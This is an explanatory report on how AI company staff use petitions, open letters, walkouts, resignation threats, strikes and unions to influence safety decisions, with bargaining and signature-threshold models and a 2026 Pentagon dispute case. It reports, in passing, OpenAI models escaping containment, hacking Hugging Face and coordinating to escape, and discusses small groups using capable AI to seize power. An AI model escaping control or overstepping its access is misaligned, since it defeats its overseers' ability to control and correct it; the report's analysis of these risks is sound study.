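# Employee collective action as leverage over AI developers' safety decisions

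## What AI company staff do together, and which decisions they try to change

Since 2018, employees of AI companies have repeatedly acted together to change what their employers build, whom they sell it to and what they disclose. They have circulated petitions, published open letters, walked out for a day and threatened to resign together. Some of these efforts got a response within months, but others have continued for years without one.

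Here, an AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains large general-purpose AI models. A safety decision is a developer's choice that changes the risk its AI poses: whether to train a model, test it further, release it, pause work on it or sell it for a given use. Collective action means steps employees take together to change their employer's decision.

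Staff activity increased sharply in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report that draws on a dozen employees. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that by late November many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was no longer safe to release their employers' strongest internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. "Many" is the reporter's word, and nobody has published a poll.

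### Who decides on safety

In an ordinary company, the chief executive runs the business, the board of directors can replace the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the board. This structure varies among AI developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose executives and board have authority over DeepMind's leadership. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of its shareholder votes. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects directors to the company's board.

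OpenAI has published more than most developers about who approves which decisions. Its *Our structure* describes a business, OpenAI Group, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, and top management approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

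That committee belongs to the Foundation and has substantial formal power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the terms that Delaware's attorney general secured in 2025: the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the Group's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally asked to delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, finds this somewhat reassuring but found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff. It also objects that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the Group.

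Ordinary employees have no formal role in this governance. Many of them own shares (current and former employees and investors together held 47% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed), but only the Foundation can choose directors. Staff do make many smaller decisions through their work. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI employees made many of the safety decisions in the Hugging Face incident, including how to test an unreleased model and what to do on finding that models were coordinating to escape. Collective action is mostly an attempt to influence the bigger decisions, on which staff have no vote.

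### The forms of action, from cheap to costly

Leverage is the ability to make refusing a demand worse for the company than granting it. The usual forms of joint action can be roughly ranked by how much participants risk or give up, and those that require more of participants also tend to hurt the company more.

Signing an internal petition takes about an hour and loses employees some goodwill with their managers. The petition is awkward for the company, but it can be kept from customers and journalists, and managers learn how many people object and who they are. They may even welcome it. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a commentary on a book discussed in the next part, warns that it is in management's short-run interest to use feedback as a safety valve, which lets dissenters vent without changing anything.

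People who sign a public letter reveal their names to current and future employers, unless they sign anonymously, but the letter reaches customers, recruits and legislators, whose opinions the company cares about. Letters have less effect as people sign more of them. Some AI workers joked in September 2026 that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, The Irish Times reported. When people sign so freely, an executive can learn little from a signature about what the signer would do next.

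Refusing a task is the first step that withholds labour. Staff who refuse lose the assignment and risk discipline or dismissal. The company has to find someone else, which may be easy or nearly impossible depending on how rare the skill is. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's researchers jointly decline to build a type of model that would be harder for people to monitor.

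In a walkout, staff leave their desks for a few hours or a day. They risk losing pay and being reprimanded, while the company loses up to a day's work and gets a lot of bad press. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes the industry's largest walkout, in which 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day in November 2018. They were protesting sexual harassment and misconduct rather than anything related to AI. The protest helped end forced arbitration for Google's full-time staff, who had been barred from taking disputes with the company to court.

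A threat of mass resignation greatly raises the stakes for both sides. Participants lose almost nothing if the company gives in, but if it refuses, they must either leave, giving up their salaries and any unvested shares, or stay and show that they were bluffing. The company could lose the ability to build models at all.

Strikers stop work until their employer responds to their demands, so neither side knows in advance how much it will lose. Strikers go without pay, and the employer may fill their jobs during the strike. A developer racing rivals could, in a stoppage of several weeks, lose a lead that it can't regain by spending more money.

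A union comes last because it takes longest to build and binds both sides longest. Members spend months organising and accept a lasting, sometimes hostile, relationship with management. The company gains a permanent counterpart, and if it recognises the union, or the law makes it do so, it must bargain with the union on the terms of a whole group of staff. The order is only approximate, since joining a union may well be a smaller sacrifice for any one person than going on strike. Astral Codex Ten expects AI staff to stop short of formal recognition and rely on looser groups.

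### Leaving, speaking alone and acting together

The standard terms for these actions come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. A Tufts University page on the book describes two basic choices for people who are dissatisfied with a group. Exit means leaving, which ends their part in what the group does and may also signal that something is wrong. Voice means staying and trying to persuade the other members or the leaders to change course, which is often harder and more stressful than leaving. Hirschman wrote about customers, members and citizens, as Psych Safety note, and argued from examples without testing the idea, so applying it to AI researchers is an extension. The extension is still useful because the strongest form of staff pressure, a threat of mass resignation, combines the two choices by using the prospect of exit to persuade leaders to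 change course.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and said publicly that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". One person's resignation rarely hurts a large company much, and the person who leaves gives up any further say inside it. An employee who tells a regulator, a journalist or the public about a danger can do the company far more damage, but bears all the risk alone. Joint action spreads that risk, since a company can dismiss one employee much more easily than several hundred.

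In practice these categories overlap. After Coxon's post, colleagues at several companies urged their executives to pause development, and a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, invited those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter together. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they addressed it to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and an advisory council, which are nearly all the bodies that could act on it. OpenAI says the three broke rules on handling sensitive information. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its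 near-term interests. It is unclear from the public record which account is right.

### Four kinds of demand

Staff have asked for four rather different things:

- **Drop a use or a customer.** Project Maven letter, Google, April 2018.
- **Change who governs the company.** OpenAI staff letter, November 2023.
- **Allow staff to speak.** Right-to-warn letter, June 2024.
- **Slow development, or attach conditions to it.** Pacing the Frontier petition, July 2026.

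The demands differ in who can grant them. Executives can drop a contract on their own authority and can estimate what that would cost, but a demand to drop a contract deals with only one project. Belfield quotes two anonymous Google employees who, a few months after the Maven protest, were already opposing the next project, a censored search engine for China, and complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Employees who make demands about governance try to address projects in advance by changing the people who approve them, which only a board, or whoever appoints the board, can agree to. Freedom to speak depends mostly on contracts and company policy. Granting it costs the company little revenue but exposes it to criticism it cannot control.

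A slowdown is the hardest demand to grant, because a developer that pauses alone may give a competitor the lead. That helps explain why the July 2026 petitioners went to the US government. They requested an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. Conditions are easier for one company to accept than a halt. For example, Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff hold developers to a fixed date for hiring independent evaluators with the same access as employees.

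### Why rivals have to care

AI developers hire from the same small pool of people. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) follows Belfield in attributing AI workers' bargaining power to high demand for their skills and a limited supply. Suppose staff at one developer win a promise that they may criticise its safety record after they leave. A researcher with offers from that company and a competitor can then ask the competitor for the same promise. The competitor can match it, offer more pay instead, or lose some of the candidates who care. If enough of them care, recruits will come to expect the promise everywhere. Wiblin, who advocates such pressure, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are already scared that hiring and retention will suffer if their staff conclude that they work for the bad guys. This is his own reading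 of the companies.

One suggestive precedent concerns police use of facial recognition. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, which summarises research on how AI companies govern themselves, activism by workers and investors helped push several competing companies to change their practices. But research by non-profit groups had prompted the activism, and the 2020 protests against racism and police brutality added heavy public pressure, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the staff contributed.

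Staff at different companies can also make agreements with each other. An executive who says "if we don't build it, our competitor will" has a weaker argument if the competitor's researchers have also promised to refuse. Executives are wary of making such agreements themselves. The Irish Times reported that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause.

### The question for the evidence

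When does staff pressure change a safety decision, and in which direction?

It is hard to tell whether a protest changed a decision, because the decision may have had other causes. Around the time when some of Anthropic's staff wanted training to stop, the company pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Staff pressure may have contributed, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the July petition himself and had been calling publicly for a slower pace since September, so he may have needed little persuading. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract, but hundreds of workers who signed letters and organised demonstrations against a May 2021 cloud contract had not ended it as of 2024, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). The later contract barred the suppliers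 from cutting off service because of boycott pressure.

Petitions and threats to resign do not necessarily favor caution, since employees who want a faster release, or whose shares would gain from one, can use them too. In the OpenAI letter of November 2023, employees sided with a dismissed chief executive against the board that had removed him.

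## Why losing staff is costly to an AI developer

When staff make a demand, their employer can compare what it would lose by agreeing with what it might lose by refusing. In a simple bargaining model, the company concedes when

q × D(k) + R > C

Here k is the number of employees who might leave, D(k) is what the company would lose if they all left, and q is the chance they would leave. R is the harm refusing would do to the company's reputation and recruiting even if everyone stayed. C is what the company would lose by conceding, such as revenue from a cancelled contract or its competitive position during a pause.

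In a hypothetical case, 50 researchers threaten to leave unless their company meets a demand. Replacing them would cost $5 million each, and losing them all would delay the next model, at a cost of $200 million, so D(50), the total cost of losing them, is $450 million. R, the cost of refusing whether or not they leave, is $10 million. If managers see a 20% chance that the researchers will leave, refusing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $450 million + $10 million = $100 million, and the company will meet any demand that costs less than that. At a 90% chance, the limit rises to $415 million.

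So the same 50 people can win a demand four times as expensive if their managers believe them. Larger numbers don't easily make up for low credibility. With q still at 0.2 and the delay still costing $200 million, the group would need 365 researchers to reach the $415 million limit. The real number would be somewhat lower, since a larger group would cause a longer delay. Organisers with 50 half-committed signatories may gain more by strengthening their commitment than by collecting another hundred signatures.

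The more a demand would cost the company, the less likely the threat is to work. If a pause would cost $1 billion, neither version of the threat is enough, but a promise to let former staff criticise the company might cost only a few million dollars, so staff could win it even when q is low. The cost of meeting a demand, C, is also lower when managers already want what the staff are asking for.

### Why a whole team costs more than its members

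In the example, one departure costs $5 million, while fifty together cost $9 million each. The difference is the cost of delay, which comes largely from losing knowledge that nobody has written down. Researchers call this knowledge the recipe, according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on China's market for AI talent. The recipe covers how large to make a model, how to mix the data, which training methods to use and what has already failed. The remaining researchers can teach it to a newcomer when one colleague leaves, but if the whole team goes, the company may have to repeat experiments that cost tens of millions of yuan each.

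Departing staff may also take their know-how to a competitor. In a Chinese essay on AI pay, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, 宁 (2026) argues that companies base their offers to a researcher on how much they would lose if a rival hired that person. If so, a team that moves to a competitor harms its old employer more than a team that leaves the industry.

Departures can also lead to more departures. In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, who ran the team of 50 to 60 people behind Apple's own AI models, left for Meta, which had reportedly offered him more than $200 million over several years. Three colleagues followed him, and other Apple researchers went to OpenAI, Cohere and xAI. About a dozen key people left Apple's AI organisation that year, according to 이's Korean newspaper report, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*. Apple divided the team among several managers and replaced its head of AI in December.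 Apple was already struggling with its AI products, so the departures may not fully explain these changes.

D(k) stops steepening once a team is too small to train a model, because the next departure then adds little. D(k) also treats all k employees as interchangeable, which they aren't. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that frontier research needs the smallest group of people who can keep the whole system in their heads. If he is right, a dozen signatures from that group matter more than several hundred from the rest of the company.

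### How scarce the researchers are

Aaron Sines, a recruiter whom 이 quotes, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can build and deploy a large general-purpose model. A headhunter told Wallstreetcn that about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining effort, the first and most expensive stage of training. Recruiters benefit when clients think talent is scarce, so both estimates may be low.

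Pay is better evidence, because companies have to spend the money. Pave (2026), a company that sells compensation data, found that newly hired senior AI research scientists received a median share grant of about $4.1 million. At the most senior levels, the top tenth of grants at heavily funded private companies around San Francisco reached $45 million to $60 million. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI's London office, with an average of 110 employees in 2025, spent about £2.3 million per employee on salary, shares and benefits that year, roughly double the year before. That average includes sales and policy staff, so the researchers probably cost more. Given these figures, $5 million to replace a researcher looks reasonable.

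The best-known figure is less certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received one, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher who had moved to Meta, said he had not. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, told interviewers that the offers were real and cheap compared with the value the researchers create.

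Retention figures are harder to interpret. 宁 cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, yet Meta continued to train models throughout. Losing 785 people one at a time, with replacements arriving as they go, is clearly much less disruptive than losing them all in the same week. The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, mostly because its research staff had grown by about 150%. If anything, the short tenure suggests that Anthropic is good at making newcomers useful quickly, which would lower D(k). Pave offers a cleaner comparison, in which 21.8% of non-managerial AI and machine-learning staff left their jobs over twelve months, against 16.8% of software engineers at the same companies.

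Employers seem to worry about losing staff. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that frequent departures delay projects, unsettle the people who remain and force companies to pay repeatedly for the same few researchers. Shortly before a union vote, staff at Google DeepMind's London office told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that attrition was a major concern for the human resources team and that DeepMind had made no layoffs in years. These staff support the union, so they have reason to exaggerate their importance, but the absence of layoffs fits what they say about attrition.

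### When a threat to leave is believable

A job offer from a rival raises q the most. Someone with an offer can leave without losing income, and managers know it. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, cites an estimate by the data company SignalFire that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI. OpenAI's managers therefore have good reason to believe that their staff could find work elsewhere. An offer to a whole group, like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff in November 2023, raises q even more, because nobody has to wonder whether their colleagues will find work.

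A company can pay selected people to stay, which lowers both k and q without conceding anything. When Meta was recruiting from OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI's leaders reportedly talked day and night with staff who had offers and reworked their pay. In a dispute over safety, a company could do the same for the ten signatories it most needs. Organisers can withstand this only if those ten care more about the demand than about the raise.

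Unvested shares weaken an employee's threat to quit. Employees earn, or "vest", a share grant over several years and usually forfeit the unvested part if they leave. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would give up $3 million by leaving after the first. A competitor can make up the loss with its own grant, so unvested shares do less to retain employees whom rivals want to hire than those who would leave the industry.

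Employees keep their vested shares when they leave, which can make leaving easier. Exame calculates that an Anthropic employee who received $100,000 in shares in 2023 would have had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, ignoring dilution and restrictions on selling. Someone with that much can live without a salary once they can sell the shares. But a mass departure would also reduce the value of the leavers' own shares, so managers may take a threat to leave less seriously when it comes from employees with large shareholdings.

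Visas make it harder for some staff to quit. A foreign researcher in the US on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A researcher with an offer from a rival mostly faces paperwork, but one without an offer may have to move their family abroad.

All of this depends on a strong job market. 宁 argues that employers pay extra for whichever skill is the current bottleneck, so a researcher's pay can fall when the bottleneck moves, even if their ability is unchanged. It also depends on how much cash employers have. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and Amazon's investment was about to exceed the cash its operations brought in. If AI revenue disappoints and the companies cut back, staff will get fewer offers and their threats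 to leave will carry less weight. This may already be happening to less sought-after staff. Steinhorn reports layoffs and job insecurity among tech workers at companies including Meta, Google and Microsoft.

The most believable threat, joining a competitor, has a further drawback when the demand is about safety. Researchers who leave over a dangerous project and take their methods to a rival do not reduce the number of companies that could build it, and they may speed the rival up. Leaving the industry avoids this, but fewer people can afford to do it.

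### What automation does to staff leverage

AI developers now use their own models to do much of the work of building new ones. If the models replace researchers, D(k) falls. Suppose, in the invented example, that AI cuts the replacement cost from $5 million to $1 million per person and the cost of delay from $200 million to $50 million. D(50) is then $100 million, and even if the researchers are 90% likely to carry out their threat, they can win only demands worth less than $100 million. Before automation, they could win demands worth that much even if managers thought they probably wouldn't carry out the threat.

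Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI research and development. In September 2026 it said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The scale behind these figures, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI can do most of the job from only a broad instruction, with a person overseeing it. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI did at least large chunks of a task under close human direction. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

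Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calculated the 26% figure itself from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers, because a human still supervises every AL4 task.

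In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic's research after studying it for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Humans were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or that much of the work it speeds up doesn't limit the overall pace. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic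 in October 2026* (2026) relied on for its main conclusions about risk.

Some people expect the remaining human work to disappear soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that, on a naive extrapolation of METR's results, AI systems could be designing and building their own successors without human help in less than a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could start to make researchers obsolete in 2027, so they should organise before then. Union supporters at DeepMind make the same argument about timing, and Exame reports that some researchers are trying to secure their finances now because they expect their bargaining power to shrink. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious and calls such self-improvement possible but "not inevitable".

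Automation may also make the remaining staff harder to do without. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slow parts take up most of the time, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has said that human review of code is already its bottleneck, according to The Decoder, and the company describes a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If ten of those 100 people left, the company could lose as much output as 1,000 employees used to produce. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The people who make those contributions still have a lot of leverage.

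As AI takes over research tasks, the researchers who did them may lose leverage first, while the few who choose experiments and review results may gain it until AI can do that work too. During that period, a petition with 500 names would matter less than a refusal by a dozen of those few. A group that small can agree more easily, but the company can also choose its members for their loyalty and pay each of them enough to stay.

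The prospect of automation also affects bargaining now, because a company that expects to need fewer researchers in a year has a reason to stall, or to make promises that nobody will be able to enforce later. Staff who expect the same should probably ask for things that will outlast their leverage, such as contractual rights for former employees or outside evaluators with guaranteed access. These are much more useful than a verbal promise to be careful with the model after next.

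### Staff refusal as a check on power

Some researchers see staff's ability to refuse as a safeguard against much worse things than a bad product decision. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how AI could slowly erode human control, makes this argument about governments. It observes that rulers depend on soldiers, police and intelligence officers, who can overthrow a government that antagonises them too much or stand aside while others do so. If AI takes over their work, the government has less need to keep them on its side.

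*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies' internal use of advanced models, applies similar reasoning to coups. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot, but a small group with very capable AI might be able to carry one out alone. Such plots would also leave less of a paper trail, because fewer people would pass on instructions.

The analogy with AI developers is fairly close. An executive who wanted to use a model to seize power, or to hide a dangerous capability from the board, would currently need engineers to train the model, run it and keep quiet about the plan, and each of them could refuse. But these are arguments about what could happen, and neither paper shows that staff at an AI company have stopped such a plan. Employees also need to know what they are helping to build, and a company can divide up a secret project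 so that few of them do.

### What a research strike would stop

If every researcher at an AI developer stopped work, its deployed models would keep running and the company would still collect subscriptions. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, told Steinhorn that these systems need "continuous maintenance" and that AI companies can't afford strikes. Her claim is more convincing if the engineers who run the service also strike. If only researchers strike, the company loses future models before it loses current revenue.

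If staff left, the first losses would come from training runs already under way. A large run can fail because of unstable calculations or a bad setting, and Ning estimates that a few wasted days can cost tens of millions of yuan or more in electricity and hardware wear. Managers could pause the run as a precaution, but they would then be paying for idle chips.

Over the following weeks, experiments would pile up. AI agents could keep working for a while, but someone has to check their results and decide what to try next. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If all research stopped for four weeks at a company progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it would lose nearly eight weeks of progress at the old pace. Customers and investors might notice only when a release was late, which could take months. Strikers would therefore need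 enough savings to last until then, or managers who looked ahead and settled early.

A research strike suits some demands better than others. Staff who want development to slow down get part of what they want by striking, because the strike itself slows research. It does much less for staff who object to a military customer, because that customer already has the model. To affect the customer, the engineers who maintain its system would have to refuse to work on it.

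Strikers would also need to decide whether safety staff should keep working. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system escalates about 50 of its highest-priority cases of agent behaviour to human reviewers each week. If the reviewers went on strike too, thousands of agents would keep working with less human oversight. Hospital staff on strike usually keep emergency departments open, and AI staff would need a similar arrangement for the people who monitor the agents.

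## How a staff letter gathers signatures

Before employees can threaten anything together, they have to find out who would join them, and they usually do this by circulating a letter. Signing it poses a collective action problem, because each signer takes a personal risk while everyone who agrees with the letter shares the gain, including those who never signed.

Suppose 1,000 engineers want their company to turn down a contract, and winning would be worth $20,000 to each of them. Every signature raises the chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points and costs the signer $500 in damaged career prospects. If all 1,000 sign, they have a 50% chance of winning, which is worth $10,000 to each of them. But an engineer's own signature adds only $10 to her expected gain, so if they all consider only their own interests, each will leave the signing to others and nobody will sign.

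Some people sign anyway because they would be ashamed not to. The risk to each signer also falls as the list grows. An engineer who would pay $100 for a clear conscience will not sign while she expects signing to cost her $500, but she will once 200 others have signed and the expected cost has fallen to $50.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before joining does that person more good than harm. His main illustration was riots. A few "instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while respectable citizens may wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined in.

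In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, each person has a threshold, the number of names they need to see on a letter before they sign it. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 signs first. The person at 1 sees one name and signs, which brings in the person at 2, and eventually all 100 have signed. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two names, so the letter would stop at one.

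Under the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), all 100 people will sign a letter only if, at every signature count L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. In the altered group, this condition fails at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

Opinion in the two groups is almost identical, so a manager who judges discontent by the number of signatures can be badly wrong. In a more extreme case, each of the 100 people would sign if just one other person already had. On average, they care far more than the first group did, but nobody signs because nobody will go first.

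The original model exaggerates how fragile a letter is, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko replaced that assumption with a probability of joining:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is a person's threshold and L is the share of the group already taking part, both as percentages, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. When m is 0.2, someone who is waiting for two names out of 100 but sees only one still has a 45% chance of signing. In the paper's simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. It could also start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, and its effects were stronger in larger groups.

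A letter to thousands of employees is therefore unlikely to stall because it is one signature short. A large shortfall is much harder to overcome. If a tenth of the staff have signed and everyone else is waiting for half to sign, the same formula gives each of them about a 1 in 3,000 chance of signing at each step.

People also respond only to the signers they know about. An engineer who would sign once 20 colleagues had may know of only three, because the other 17 work in another building. A public count of signatures would let the engineer know that all 20 had signed.

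### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's opinions in public to avoid the consequences of telling the truth. He used the idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who had privately wanted them. In a company, ten engineers who dislike a contract may sit through the same meeting without objecting, and each may leave thinking the other nine approve.

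A letter can bring employees' private opinions into the open, but it can also lead people to endorse opinions they don't hold. Once most of a team has signed, someone who disagrees may sign to avoid an awkward conversation. The number of signatures can therefore overstate support as well as understate it.

Employees may stay silent even when they know their colleagues' views. The political scientist Michael Chwe showed that people who will act only together need common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose Ana and Ben will each sign only if the other does, and a friend privately tells each of them that the other objects to the contract. Ana knows that Ben objects, but she doesn't know that he has heard about her objection. He may think she is content and stay silent, so she stays silent too. A public page showing both views would remove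 this doubt if each knew that the other had read it.

### How organisers close the gaps

One remedy is a conditional signature, which takes effect only when the list reaches a set number. Suppose the organisers in the group that stalled at one name promise to keep the list secret until it has 51 names. The 51 people who want no more than 50 co-signers can now sign safely. Once the letter is published with their names, the person who was waiting for 51 signs, and then everyone else does.

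The organisers have to guess how many signatures to require, though. With a threshold of two, this letter would have failed, because only one person would sign with a single companion. With a threshold of 100, any one refusal would make it fail. Someone also has to hold the list until the threshold is reached, and if it leaks, people who agreed to sign only alongside others will be exposed without them. Collecting conditional signatures also takes time, which staff may not have if their employer is about to sign a contract.

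Organisers can instead keep the names secret and release them all on a fixed date, whatever the total. Nobody has to be the first to sign publicly, but signers must guess how many others will join them. Employees who would sign only after seeing colleagues' names also can't see them until the release.

Anonymous but verified signing lowers the risk further. An organiser checks that each signer works at the company, then publishes the total and withholds the names of those who ask for anonymity. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed an open letter about the company's AI plans (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Anonymity makes a letter a weaker signal, because managers learn how many people object but not whether those people would be hard to replace or have offers elsewhere. Readers must also trust the organiser's checks, and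 signers must trust the organiser to protect any records of their identities.

An early signature from a senior scientist reassures junior staff, because the company would find it awkward to punish them for agreeing with their boss. But senior people have more to lose and may want softer wording in return for signing. Some of their juniors may also sign mainly to please them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

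Organisers used several of these methods in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was trying to change the terms on which it bought AI. Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account of the dispute. The department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to government, and in September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

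In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but thought current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved.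 He also said the Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards.

The Pentagon carried out the first two threats. Hegseth made a formal supply-chain determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

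### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was refusing, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI over the same uses. Suppose Google's executives would rather refuse, but expect OpenAI to accept. They would lose the contract if they refused, and the Pentagon would get its surveillance tools anyway. OpenAI's executives could reason the same way about Google, and a negotiator could encourage both fears.

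"We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter to the leaders of both companies, described this tactic and said, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Its stated aim was to create "shared understanding", which is close to Chwe's common knowledge. It asked the leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

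By 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February, more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The total passed 330 the next day, according to *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), a public petition that reproduced the letter. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a blog post that credits a screenshot of the letter's own page, reports 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. The blog post is a weak source, but its figures are consistent with the earlier and later counts. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly a thousand.

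Google had six times as many signatories as OpenAI in the 28 February count, but Axios reports that Alphabet has nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000. About 0.3% of Alphabet's staff had therefore signed, compared with at least 0.9% of OpenAI's. Most of Alphabet's employees don't work on AI, so the proportion among its AI researchers was probably much higher.

The organisers said they had no affiliation with any AI company or political group and had verified every signer as a current employee. They let signers withhold their names from the public. About half had done so when the total was a little over 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Readers could look up the signers who gave their names, but had to rely on the organisers' verification for the rest.

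The total more than tripled in two days. Each new batch of names may have persuaded more people to sign. The Pentagon's move against Anthropic also became public on 27 February, the first of those days, and may have persuaded people who paid no attention to the count. The two effects can't be separated using the published totals.

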